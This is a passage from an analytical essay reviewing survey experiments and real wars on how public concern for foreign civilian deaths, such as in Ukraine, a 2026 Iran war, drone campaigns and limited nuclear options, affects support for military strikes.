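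In the survey, people who said they heard more about civilian casualties than about any other aspect of the war were more likely to approve of American support for Ukraine when asked again later. That could be because people who sympathize with Ukraine pay more attention to such news, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, some of the 1,200 participants read that Russia's invasion had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, while others read a general article about the war. The article about casualties raised support for aid by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.18 points when the experiment was repeated with a nationally representative sample. In another experiment, support was 0.22 points higher when the victims were civilians rather than the same number of soldiers. Measures of empathy rose along with support, though that link is a correlation.

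In the last experiment, 300 Americans each compared ten pairs of invented wars, each between an American ally and an adversary, and chose which ally should get more help. Civilian casualties on each side could be zero, a few thousand, or between 40,000 and 100,000. Participants were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose an ally with the highest number of civilian casualties than one with none. The number of civilian casualties the ally was said to have caused on the adversary's side had no significant effect.

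So Americans did not noticeably penalize an ally for killing or injuring tens of thousands of people. However, they had to choose between the two allies and also read about the ally's own suffering, so the result does not show that they would accept the same toll from an American attack. The findings about Ukraine are more clearly relevant to an attacker, because killing many civilians may increase support abroad for arming the victim. That would hurt the attacker even if its own voters did not care about the deaths.

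### The prompting objection

Survey researchers have long known that a question can suggest ideas to the people answering it. Someone with no firm view of an air strike may object to it simply because the question mentions that it will kill civilians. Others may say they object because they feel they ought to, whatever they think privately. On this view, the experiments measure how people respond when reminded of civilian deaths, rather than a concern that they would consider when voting.

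Answers to ordinary polls depend heavily on whether the question mentions civilian deaths. Johns and Davies review earlier research in which support for war dropped by about ten percentage points when a question mentioned civilian casualties, and by 17 points when it specified 2,000 civilian deaths. In 2015, 58 percent of Americans told Pew that they approved of drone strikes on extremists. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* describes a later YouGov survey that first reminded people that airstrikes "also kill some civilians". Almost two-thirds then agreed that the United States should not use airstrikes if it means killing innocent civilians. The public may not have changed its mind between the surveys, since the later question made the deaths hard to ignore and gave respondents little to weigh them against.

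Vignettes, the short stories used in survey experiments, reduce the problem. They place the death toll among other details, such as the target and the government's case for attacking it, so that it stands out less. Each person reads only one version and cannot tell that the researchers are testing the effect of the number. Most importantly, everyone in the Iran experiment read that civilians would die, whether the toll was 50 or 50,000, so that reminder cannot explain why support was lower at the higher toll.

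That defense covers comparisons between stated numbers of deaths, but not comparisons with a story that doesn't mention civilian deaths. In the factory experiment, the people who read about 100 deaths were given a number and also reminded of civilians, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Walsh's basic story, by contrast, says that the strike will kill no civilians. This also draws attention to civilians, but as a point in the strike's favor, and may raise support above what it would be if the story didn't mention them. A government that bombed an empty building would probably make the same point to its public, so the comparison may be realistic even if it exaggerates how much people care about civilian deaths when nobody reminds them.

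Vignettes are also unrealistic because they give people a clear figure from a neutral expert. Johns and Davies searched The New York Times and The Washington Post for 2003 to 2011 and found that stories about the Iraq war mentioned civilian deaths fairly often but tended to dispute the number or leave it out. They therefore describe their results as the potential for casualty aversion, not its actual effect in any war. Since the number mattered most in their experiments, a government could avoid much of the public reaction to civilian deaths by keeping the number uncertain.

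### Amiriyah and the war with Iran

During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad, killing several hundred civilians, many of them children. In one poll of Americans, 92 percent had heard of the bombing. Yet, as Johns and Davies recount from earlier research, polls showed no visible drop in the strong support for the war.

This does not quite contradict the experiments, because polls usually ask whether people approve or disapprove, and someone who moves from strong to moderate support still counts as a supporter. When most people support a war strongly, as in 1991, an effect of a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale could leave the approval rate unchanged. But a public that reacts this mildly to several hundred deaths does little to constrain a popular war.

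The 2026 war with Iran was never popular in the United States. It began on February 28, and in its first hours an American missile hit a school. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) puts the death toll at 156, most of them young children. PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* puts it at an estimated 175 students and staff, and reports that more than 1,000 civilians had died in the conflict by the end of the first week.

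A Marist poll of 1,591 adults taken from March 2 to 4 found that 44 percent supported military action and 56 percent opposed it. According to PBS News, support had been fairly steady since January, before the bombing started. The first days of the war, including the deaths at the school, therefore made little net difference to opinion. Wars often begin with a patriotic surge in support, and this one did not, so the deaths may have canceled out a gain. Erin Hurley, in Georgetown University's *Does U.S. Public Opinion Support President Trump on the War in Iran*, offers another explanation for the missing surge, that the administration skipped the months of persuasion that preceded the wars of 1991 and 2003.

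Support in YouGov's surveys then fell from 35 percent in mid-March to 31 percent by April 20, though the wording changed during that time, according to *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, Ramsay and Gallagher's (2026) review of polls from the first two months. YouGov's *U.S. war with Iran remains unpopular* (2026) found 34 percent in favor and 53 percent opposed in early April. By late July, support was at one in three in a Reuters/Ipsos poll (Erickson and Lange, 2026, *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war*).

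Civilian deaths may have contributed to this decline, but they were probably not the main cause. YouGov found that 65 percent of people who said gas prices near them were going up a lot opposed the war, compared with 30 percent of those who saw no increase. Opposition to the war may itself explain some of that gap, because opponents of a war are more likely to notice its costs. Ramsay and Gallagher argue that the public's rejection of the war went well beyond gas prices, but the complaints they emphasize are neglected diplomacy, slow military progress and poor planning, not Iranian deaths.

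Americans expressed concern for Iranian civilians when pollsters asked. In the Institute for Global Affairs survey, 55 percent said it would be morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. Good Morning America (2026) cites a Marquette poll in which 62 percent said the United States should not attack Iran's bridges and power plants. Both questions described the targets as civilian, which may have prompted some of this concern.

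The answers also followed party lines. In a Pew Research Center survey in late March, 41 percent of Americans said the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran, and 45 percent said it was not. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 65 percent said it was doing enough, while 68 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners said it was not. Both groups could read the same reports about the school, but many people probably judged the war's conduct to fit the opinion they already had of the war. A correlation between concern for civilians and opposition to the war therefore does not show that the concern caused the opposition.

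The evidence from real wars and experiments is consistent with the number of civilian deaths having a small effect on public support. It does not support the idea that a single terrible strike will turn a public against a war, though a leader might still believe this.

### From opinion to policy

Casualty aversion restrains a government only if public opinion affects what the government does. Public opinion had little effect on the decision to start the war with Iran. Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026) calls the war unique among modern American wars because polls consistently showed public opposition. In CNN's poll from the first weekend, which Ramsay and Gallagher include in their review, 62 percent said that President Trump should need approval from Congress for any further military action. In a mid-March Reuters/Ipsos poll, two-thirds of respondents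 wanted to end American involvement quickly, even without achieving all its goals. A ceasefire followed in April, but Trump then blockaded Iran, and both sides were stepping up their strikes again by late July.

Public opinion can also restrain leaders before they act, if they expect a backlash and want to avoid it. Polls cannot detect this, because the public does not react to an attack that never happens. The evidence has to come from leaders' behavior, and it is mixed. Trump could still run for re-election when he called off the strikes on Iran in 2019, but the Constitution barred him from another term when he went to war in 2026. The two decisions differ in too many other ways to prove that the prospect of re-election explains the different outcomes. Durante and Zhuravskaya's findings on the timing of Israel's attacks are firmer evidence that governments anticipate public anger, but not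 that this saves lives.

Voters eventually responded to the war with Iran. In the Institute for Global Affairs survey, 56 percent of Americans, including 45 percent of Republicans, said the war had at least some effect on which candidates they supported. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) lists the war among the issues that cost the Republicans control of both chambers of Congress in November. By then eight months had passed since the missile hit the school, and voters were also angry about prices and the course of the war. A president planning a single night of strikes could reasonably expect the number of foreigners killed to affect the next election even less.

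## What publics will accept civilian deaths for

People may accept more civilian deaths in one attack than in another because they value the result more, which raises B in the inequality from the first section, or because they care less about each person killed, which lowers k. A survey that shows only a rise in support cannot distinguish between these reasons. The difference matters because someone who accepts deaths for a great benefit may still object when the benefit is small, while someone with a very low k will hardly object in either case.

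### Sparing their own soldiers

Many Americans would accept enormous numbers of foreign deaths to save American soldiers. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested this with a modern version of President Truman's 1945 choice between invading Japan and dropping the atomic bomb. In the scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members (*When the world's at stake*, War on the Rocks). The president can continue a ground invasion, which will probably kill another 20,000, or bomb the city of Mashhad, deliberately killing civilians to shock Iran's government into surrender.

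Each respondent read about one kind of bombing. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67 percent preferred a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 civilians to the ground invasion, and 55.6 percent preferred a nuclear strike with the same toll. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half preferred the nuclear strike even when it would kill 2 million. On a separate question, CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from Sagan's research center at Stanford, reports that 60 percent would approve if the president went ahead with the nuclear strike, at either toll.

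So some people who preferred the invasion would still have backed a president who chose the bomb, and the president would not have lost any support by killing 20 times as many civilians. Sagan said in Stanford News (2017) that the public's commitment to sparing noncombatants was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

Every version of that story put 20,000 soldiers at risk, so it could not show how the number of soldiers affected support for a strike. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, varied that number in the same scenario, surveying 2,957 Americans in late 2024 who had signed up for paid online surveys. When the story mentioned the war's political costs but no American deaths, about 14 percent preferred a nuclear strike. That share rose to more than 20 percent when continuing the war would kill 100 Americans. At 40,000 American deaths,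 50 percent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 35.9 percent supported one that would kill 2 million.

The number of Iranian deaths made little difference until the expected American toll reached 8,000. Slovic and colleagues think people compared the two tolls as a ratio, so 40,000 dead soldiers seemed like a lot next to 100,000 dead civilians but very few next to 2 million.

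Much of the rise in support may occur because saving more soldiers raises B. But people who would kill 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers must give each foreign death almost no weight, unless they mainly wanted to end the war sooner. Many of them also held punitive views on other subjects. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight such views each person held, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People with five or more were almost five times as likely to choose the nuclear strike as people with one or none. For part of the public, a low k may be a lasting attitude largely unrelated to the war in question.

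Americans make similar trade-offs on a smaller scale. Sagan and Valentino ran three experiments on a large representative sample in August 2014 and described them for OpenGlobalRights. In one, American forces could attack a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory with artillery, which would kill 200 Afghan civilians and no Americans, or with a house-to-house assault, which would kill American soldiers but no civilians. When the assault would kill five soldiers, 50.5 percent preferred it. Nearly half would have let 40 Afghan civilians die for each American saved. When the assault would kill 50 soldiers, nearly three-quarters preferred the artillery.

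In experiments reported in *Inconstant Care* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2023), Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to protect their own forces at the expense of foreign civilians. Nationalism and the belief that soldiers had not consented to risk their lives helped explain who put soldiers first. Both attitudes were stronger in Israel, which drafts most of its soldiers, than in the United States and Britain, which rely on volunteers.

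A missile or drone strike on a distant building puts few of the attacker's soldiers in danger, so a government could not easily defend the civilian deaths by saying it had saved its own soldiers' lives. It would have to argue that the strike had prevented or shortened a war.

### The dispute over the Iran result

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery doubted that Americans were so willing to bomb a city. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated a key question from the Iran survey with some variations. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Carpenter had already said this more bluntly in the title of a 2019 Duck of Minerva blog post, *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong*.

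Their best evidence comes from the order of the questions. According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, people were much less likely to approve the strike if the survey first asked them to think about law and ethics. This happened whether or not they knew or agreed with the law. People familiar with the Geneva Conventions were also less likely to approve.

Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) went further in *Breaking Bad?* and argued that such surveys can create some of the support they measure. Asking people for their preference about war crimes worsened their understanding of America's legal and ethical obligations, and telling them about earlier findings could increase their support for war crimes. A question that offers the destruction of a city as one of two options may suggest that it is a legitimate choice. The previous section discussed the opposite worry, that survey questions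 exaggerate concern for civilians by mentioning them.

The critics have shown that the 60 percent figure depends on what people have just been thinking about. In a real war, opponents of the strike would talk about the law and the president would talk about dead American soldiers, and we don't know which people would have in mind. Slovic's results also suggest that Sagan and Valentino's majority is fragile, since support in the newer survey reached only 50 percent with twice as many soldiers at risk, though differences between the samples may explain the gap. But in both surveys, well over a third of Americans were willing to kill 100,000 civilians to save tens of thousands of their own troops, which is enough support to give a president considerable room to act.

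### The importance of the target

In another of the 2014 experiments, respondents read about Taliban leaders meeting in an Afghan village. A small strike had a 45 percent chance of success and would kill 20 civilians, while a large strike had a 90 percent chance and would kill 200. Some respondents read that the leaders were high-ranking and that their deaths would have a major effect on the war. Others read that the leaders were low-ranking and that killing them would have little effect.

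Among people who read about the low-ranking leaders, 44 percent still preferred the large strike. Sagan and Valentino report that support was over 20 percent lower in this group than among people who read about the important leaders, so a majority of the second group must have preferred the large strike.

The inequality shows how little weight the 44 percent gave to Afghan deaths. Choosing the large strike raises the chance of success by 0.45 and the death toll by 180, so it makes sense only if 0.45B > 180k, or B > 400k. Taken literally, this means these respondents valued killing a few unimportant Taliban leaders more than the lives of 400 Afghan civilians. Few of them can have reasoned this way, and some may simply have wanted the strike that was more likely to work. Even so, the story gave them very little benefit to weigh against 180 additional deaths.

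Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, more cleanly separated the benefit of an attack from the weight people give each civilian death. In August 2017 they surveyed 3,000 Americans about an invasion of Esor, an invented country whose government sheltered terrorists. Each person chose one planned attack from each of five pairs. The target, the expected number of civilian deaths, the attack's contribution to victory and the civilians' own part in the war varied at random.

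| Change in the attack | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| About 2,000 civilian deaths instead of two or fewer | −31 points |
| Crucial contribution to victory instead of an insignificant one | +20 points |
| Military power plant as the target instead of a civilian official | +10 points |
| Military commander as the target instead of a civilian official | +8 points |

In these attacks, which put no American soldiers at risk, 2,000 civilian deaths reduced support more than a crucial contribution to victory increased it. This seems to conflict with Johns and Davies, who found that even a thousandfold rise in deaths lowered support only slightly. Different methods probably explain much of the discrepancy. Johns and Davies gave each person one death toll, while Dill and Schubiger showed two attacks side by side. Slovic and colleagues point out that people find it hard to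 judge a number of lives on its own, but easier when they can compare it with another number.

A voter usually hears about one strike, with nothing to compare it to. A leader choosing from a list of options sees several death tolls together, and so may be more sensitive to them. But comparison can also weaken restraint. Slovic and colleagues first offered some people only the nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, then added the one that would kill 100,000. Overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose, apparently because the smaller strike seemed less bad by comparison.

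In the Esor experiment, civilian deaths reduced support by about the same amount whether or not the attack would help win the war. Dill and Schubiger expected the proportionality rule to make deaths matter less in a more valuable attack, so they take this as a sign that respondents did not apply the rule. But people can weigh deaths against military advantage while giving each death the same weight. In the inequality, a larger B can make up for a larger D while k stays the same. The result is therefore compatible with the Afghan experiment, in which the deadlier strike had more support when the target was more important.

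The same respondents also chose between strategies for the whole war, in which American soldiers would die. Three million foreign civilian casualties lowered support by about 20 points, roughly as much as 20,000 American military casualties, a ratio of about 150 to one.

People can also see moral value in a military operation. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, asked 3,360 Americans about sending forces to rescue a minority from ethnic cleansing by its own government. Support was higher when the minority wanted to be rescued, even when respondents were told to expect no losses. The minority's consent affected support about as much as the chance of success did. Expected deaths among the minority and among bystanders mattered more than consent, so local consent does not make the public indifferent to civilian deaths.

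### Whose civilians die

Americans give more weight to American civilians than to foreign ones. *Weighing Lives in War* describes a survey experiment about a fictional American operation in Afghanistan. Respondents were significantly more willing to accept the collateral deaths of foreigners than of Americans when the target was important. They were also less willing to risk soldiers' lives to protect foreigners than to protect Americans. Many valued compatriots much more highly even though they recognized that doing so was morally problematic.

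Americans also accepted the deaths of Afghans more readily than those of people from a neutral country such as India, possibly because they associated Afghan civilians with the enemy. In the third of the 2014 experiments, a large strike on a Taliban chemical weapons site would kill 500 villagers. Americans were significantly more likely to choose it when the villagers supported the Taliban politically than when they opposed it. CISAC likewise reports that higher death tolls in the Iran survey seemed to lead respondents to believe in retribution and in the victims' complicity.

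What civilians do for the enemy's war seems to matter less than their allegiance. In some of the attacks Dill and Schubiger described, the civilians at risk made a vital contribution to the war, for instance by working in munitions factories, while in others they did not actively support it. This difference did not affect which attack people chose, and a vital contribution raised their rating of an attack by only 2 percent of the scale's length. But Esor was an invented country, and respondents may have felt less hostility toward its people than toward supporters of the Taliban.

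Prejudice does not always lower k. In the Johns and Davies experiment, the Americans who were more willing to bomb a Muslim country objected to civilian deaths there about as much as to deaths elsewhere.

### Intended, foreseen and accidental deaths

People also judge an attack by whether the attacker meant to kill civilians. Stephen Roblin ran six survey experiments for a Cornell dissertation, two with nationally representative samples, which Inkstick's *Deep Dive* summarizes. Roblin found that support for using force fell as the deaths went "from accidental to foreseeable to intentional". Respondents were still concerned about civilians when the strike was militarily effective, but they reacted less strongly.

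Sagan and Valentino got a different result in the experiment with 500 villagers. Some respondents read that the strike would deliberately hit civilian homes to "send a strong signal" to other villages not to support the Taliban. Nearly two-thirds of these respondents preferred the large strike, and support was no lower than when the deaths were unintended. Dill and Schubiger also cite a comparison by Watkin and Laham, who found that people pay less attention to intention when they judge harm in war.

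The two findings may be less contradictory than they look. In the village story, the deliberate killing served as a warning to other villages, so some respondents may have disliked the intention but welcomed the warning. The large strike was also twice as likely to destroy the chemical weapons. Roblin's experiments are better evidence that intention matters in itself, and the village experiment shows that a military benefit can cancel the effect of intention.

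Foreseeable deaths matter most for a planned strike, because a casualty estimate records that someone foresaw them. If the estimate leaked, the government could no longer call the deaths an accident, so it has a reason to keep its estimates secret.

### Four explanations

Roblin distinguishes four accounts of why Americans do or don't care about foreign civilians. Each of them has trouble with some of the results.

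| Account | What moves people | Results it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Legal public | Rules of war that they have absorbed from advocates and public debate | Approval for deliberately killing 2 million Iranians; less concern for Afghans than for Indians |
| Strategic public | Winning, and bringing the troops home safely | Deaths outweighing victory when no American soldiers are at risk; 44 percent choosing the deadlier strike for almost no military gain |
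| Tribal public | Loyalty to their own group | The large effect of foreign deaths in the Esor experiment; the distinction between Afghans and Indians |
| Moral public | Instinctive judgments about harm to bystanders | No loss of support when a strike deliberately hit villagers' homes; little difference between munitions workers and uninvolved civilians |

According to Inkstick, Roblin sees the falling support for intentional killing as a sign of moral rather than legal reasoning. But the law also treats killing civilians deliberately as worse than killing them as a foreseen but unintended result, so this finding fits both explanations.

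The munitions workers are a better test because the law protects them from direct attack as it does other civilians, whereas an influential school of moral philosophy holds that people who contribute to an unjust war lose some of their protection. The views of Dill and Schubiger's respondents were closer to the law, even though only 7 percent said they knew a lot about what the laws of war demand and 22 percent had never heard of them. Dill and Schubiger suggest that years of legal language in public debate may have taught people some of the rules without their noticing, though their experiment could not test this.

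The moral account also has to deal with revenge, which is as instinctive as pity. If both count as moral intuitions, the account can explain support for a massacre as easily as opposition to one, so no survey could refute it.

Group loyalty and the wish to win best explain people's answers when American soldiers' lives are at stake. When only foreigners' lives are at risk, many people prefer to kill fewer of them and to hit military targets, which fits the legal and moral accounts better. Dill and Schubiger make a similar distinction. A missile strike on a data center would usually be the second kind of case, unless the government persuaded people that their own soldiers or families were in danger.

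### Russia and China

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and Israel. For Russia, the most useful surveys concern nuclear weapons. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) draws on a June 2024 survey of a representative sample of 1,600 people, conducted with the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. The survey's scenarios offered a nuclear strike as a way to avert military defeat.

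Of the Russians surveyed, 71 percent opposed a strike on a NATO base in Poland, even if the Russian army would otherwise lose a war in the Baltics, and 72 percent opposed a strike on a military target in Ukraine, even if Russia would otherwise lose Crimea. They look more restrained than the Americans in the Iran survey, but the scenarios are too different for a direct comparison.

The surveys also provide little evidence about attitudes toward civilian deaths. Smetana and Onderco asked about a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea, which would kill few people, if any, and 64 percent of respondents still rejected it. Most opponents of nuclear use must therefore have objected to something besides the immediate death toll, such as the danger of escalation or the weapon itself.

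Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026) reports a Levada poll from June 2026 in which 29 percent of Russians thought using nuclear weapons in the war against Ukraine could be justified and 60 percent thought it could not. The share who thought it could be justified had fallen from a peak of 39 percent in November 2024.

The Kremlin pays attention to polls. Smetana and Onderco note that Putin probably delayed mobilizing troops in 2022 mainly because he feared a public backlash. But the backlash he feared was over sending Russians to fight, so it is not evidence that Ukrainian deaths worry the Russian public.

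There is even less evidence on China. In *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang ran online experiments in June 2022 and June 2023 and found that Russia's invasion was associated with a modest increase in Chinese support for using force, including against Taiwan. Information about Western military aid to Ukraine curbed the increase. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2017) found that Chinese citizens, like people in liberal democracies, are more reluctant to use force against democracies. Neither study tested how Chinese people respond to civilian deaths, so any value of k for the Chinese public is a guess.

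### Threats to national survival

A government that calls a target a threat to national survival is mainly making a claim about B. The Esor experiment tested a milder claim. Some respondents read that terrorists in Esor were about to launch a major attack on the United States, and others read that intelligence had found no threat. Support for the invasion was higher in the first group by 25 percent of the scale's length, but expected civilian deaths made an attack less attractive by about the same amount in both groups.

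If that holds for greater dangers, a government could win support for a very deadly strike without changing how its public feels about foreign civilians. The public would still prefer a less deadly strike that removed the threat equally well. The same would be true if people believed a claim that a rival's AI project endangered the nation.

The pattern may not hold for dangers far greater than a terrorist attack, such as national destruction, because a more frightened public might give each death less weight. Sagan and Valentino also found that some people excuse deliberate killing if the cause is just. Almost half of Americans thought that soldiers who killed innocent people should not go to prison if they were fighting for a just cause (Stanford News, 2019). However, the question was about punishing soldiers, and people may forgive a soldier for an act they would not have wanted a leader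 to order.

A government's claim that survival is at stake also depends on the public's trust. In Dill and Schubiger's study, support for the invasion was lower by 10 percent of the scale's length among people who read that there was no sign of a threat from the terrorists than among people whose version did not mention whether there was one. A government that bombed a target and said survival was at stake could therefore lose support if its intelligence later proved wrong, and it would still have to explain the civilian deaths.

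## Whether force is used more readily when fewer civilians are expected to die

People may be more willing to support an attack when they expect it to kill few civilians, but their government may not attack more often as a result. Even if it does, it may kill fewer people in total if deaths per attack fall enough. Writers on drones and nuclear weapons often treat evidence of more support as evidence of more strikes or more deaths.

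### Drones and public support

Drones could make the use of force more popular in two ways. They keep the pilot out of danger, and they may kill fewer civilians because they can watch a target for hours before firing a small, accurate missile. Only the second is relevant to whether expected civilian deaths restrain states from using force.

The experiment in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that offered people pairs of attacks measured the two effects separately.

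| Change in the planned attack | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| High instead of low likelihood of civilian casualties | −16 points |
| Moderate instead of low likelihood of civilian casualties | −4 points |
| Ground troops instead of drones | −7 points |
| Crewed aircraft instead of drones | −1 point (could be chance) |
| High instead of low chance of success | +18 points |

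A high likelihood of civilian casualties reduced support for an attack more than twice as much as the use of ground troops did. Support was not measurably different for attacks by drones and by crewed aircraft, even though respondents said afterwards that crewed aircraft put Americans at more risk. This may be because recent enemies have shot down so few American pilots.

People don't seem to assume that drones kill fewer civilians than other forms of attack. In another of the book's experiments, Americans read that the United States would attack al Qaeda camps in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. They expected more American casualties with paratroopers, but thought civilian casualties were about equally likely with all three. So a government that wants credit for limiting civilian casualties has to tell the public that its attack will cause fewer of them.

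In a 2013 experiment by Walsh and Schulzke, participants recruited online read about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts in Pakistani farming villages, near the homes of civilians with no link to the insurgents. Some read that drones would fire the missiles and that only 3 percent of the people killed in similar strikes had been civilians. Others read the same figure for crewed aircraft. The rest read about bombs dropped from high altitude, with civilians making up either 35 or 50 percent of deaths.

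On a scale from 1 (strongly approve) to 4 (strongly disapprove), the average rating was 2.36 for the drones and 2.32 for the equally precise crewed aircraft. It was 3.01 for the bombing with a 35 percent civilian share and 3.14 for the bombing with 50 percent. Having a pilot again made no difference, but cutting the civilian share from 50 percent to 3 percent improved approval by about a quarter of the scale's length, far more than the 6 to 9 percent that Johns and Davies found for a thousandfold change in deaths. The descriptions of the weapons also differed, so some people may have liked the better technology. But the result fits Walsh's earlier finding that support is most sensitive to the expected toll when that toll is close to zero.

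The researchers then told everyone that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians. Satisfaction fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among people who had read about the drones, and hardly changed among those who had expected many civilian deaths. The drone group also wanted to pay the victims' families more. This supports Walsh's view that people are less forgiving when precise weapons kill civilians. Because the low estimates in Khan's investigation were so often wrong, a careful leader might hesitate to promise that an attack will kill few or no civilians.

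Critics of drones also fear that the public will care less about whether an attack is necessary when it puts few troops at risk. To test this, Walsh and Schulzke asked about 1,200 people about a plan to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge against insurgents. Half of them read that other methods, such as sending the Iraqis weapons, would probably work. Support for attacking was 10 to 20 percent lower in that half, and the drop was about as large for drones as for ground troops. This is good evidence against the critics' fear, but the experiment varied only the danger to Americans and gave no information about civilians. It therefore did not test whether people would support an unnecessary attack that would kill no one.

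### The number of strikes

According to *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), scholars increasingly agree that drones lead states to start more conflicts. It cites research finding that presidents, security officials and the American public are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The usual explanation is that drones keep the attacker's own forces safe, so even if the consensus is right, it doesn't show whether states use force more readily when they expect fewer civilian deaths.

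The American drone campaign in Pakistan is more informative. In 2008 the United States loosened its rules so that drones could strike groups of armed men who behaved like militants, even if nobody knew their names. Strikes then increased dramatically in President Obama's first term. Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* puts the civilian toll of that surge at about three deaths per strike. With civilians dying at that rate, low casualties can't explain the surge. The looser rules and the safety of the pilots are better explanations.

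Later strikes were less frequent and killed fewer civilians on average. Bennett-Jones, using data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted 371 strikes that killed between 416 and 953 civilians before Obama announced the "near certainty" standard in May 2013. The next 42 strikes killed between zero and six. *Double Standards* (2021) dates the actual change to about two years before the announcement, which fits what senior officials said in interviews. It estimates that the policy prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike.

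The drop in strikes is weak evidence against the idea that leaders strike more readily when they expect fewer civilian deaths. The standard reduced civilian deaths partly by forbidding the strikes most likely to cause them, so it would have reduced the number of strikes regardless of what leaders wanted. Al Qaeda also had fewer leaders left in Pakistan by then, and American troops were leaving Afghanistan. A fair test would need a change that made strikes less likely to kill civilians without altering the approval rules or the number of available targets.

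The figures are more useful for thinking about total deaths. If the toll falls from three civilians per strike to one, the number of strikes has to more than triple before more civilians die overall. The less deadly strikes therefore save lives if more than a third of them replace strikes that would have happened anyway at the old toll. That condition is fairly easy to meet in a war already under way, but harder to meet where the alternative was to leave the target alone.

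A less deadly clash may also provoke less retaliation. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which security professionals responded to the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and the results supported the idea that losing a drone leads to more restraint. If so, states might use force more often and still fight fewer large wars. The comparison with civilian deaths is loose, because a drone is a machine the state chose to put at risk, while a strike on its own soil may destroy something it values highly even if nobody dies.

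### Whether cleaner wars last longer

Attacks that kill fewer civilians could also raise total deaths by prolonging a war. Moyn (2021), in *The Long and the Short of the History of the Laws of War*, argues that once governments give up brutality, "the law can legitimate endless war". In his account, massacres and torture give a peace movement something to oppose. When lawyers review each target and a missile hits a single car, people argue about whether the strike was legal and stop asking whether the war should continue. Moyn's main example is Obama, who avoided the legal disputes over detaining suspected terrorists by killing them from the air.

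Moyn has good evidence that the debate changed. In 1973 the lawyer Richard Falk complained that only international lawyers had paid attention to the legal arguments about Vietnam. After 2001, journalists explained the Geneva Conventions to millions of readers. It is much harder to show that this change prolonged the post-2001 war. The United States had also abolished the draft and was losing far fewer soldiers than in Vietnam, and either of these changes could explain why the public tolerated a long war.

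The legal historian John Fabian Witt points out in Just Security's *Oh, the Humanity* that the worry is at least 250 years old. Frederick the Great thought "short and lively" wars were more humane than polite ones. Moyn responds to the nineteenth-century version of this idea by arguing that brutal wars can last a long time too. That seems right, but it also weakens Moyn's own case, because if brutality doesn't reliably shorten wars, humane conduct may not be what lengthens them.

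Witt also replies that armies fought no less before they had precise weapons and lawyers to check their targets, when they burned Dresden and Tokyo. The National Interest's *How Humane Wars are Inhumane* likewise argues that "a return to less humane war is far more likely than war's abolition". Moyn does not want more brutal wars, but he denies that humane war and brutal war are the only options.

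Who is right probably depends on the kind of war. In a war as large as the Second World War, governments were going to bomb something, so attacks that killed fewer civilians would mostly have replaced deadlier ones. The argument about endless war better fits small campaigns far from home, because the government could often have chosen not to attack. Even then, a war that kills a tenth as many civilians a year must last ten times as long to kill the same number.

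### The missile silo dispute

In the 1970s American officials argued openly that a smaller death toll would make a nuclear attack easier to order, and they counted this as an advantage. President Nixon directed the military to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear options early in 1974, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Schlesinger (1974), in *Strategic Forces*, wanted responses to a small Soviet attack "other than suicide or surrender". He thought the Soviet Union would take an American threat more seriously if carrying it out did not mean destroying both countries. Critics said such options made nuclear war "dangerously thinkable".

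Both sides therefore assumed that leaders would be more willing to use weapons that killed fewer people. They disagreed about whether that was good and whether the toll would in fact be low. The physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel traced the second dispute in *Limited Nuclear War* (Scientific American, 1976).

In March 1974 Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on American military sites might kill "hundreds of thousands" of civilians, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Senator Clifford Case asked how the Pentagon had arrived at that figure. In September Schlesinger gave the senators a computer estimate of about 800,000 deaths. The Senate had the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, review the work. Its panel, which included Drell, replied in February 1975 that the figures were "substantially too low" and that the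 imagined attack was not designed to destroy as many missiles as possible. In July the Pentagon published new estimates.

| Soviet attack | American deaths | Missile silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton warhead on each of 1,054 silos (September 1974) | 0.8 million | Not given |
| Two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo | 5.6 million | 42% |
| Two 3-megaton warheads on each silo | 18.3 million | 80% |
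| Two 1-megaton warheads on each silo, plus bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% |

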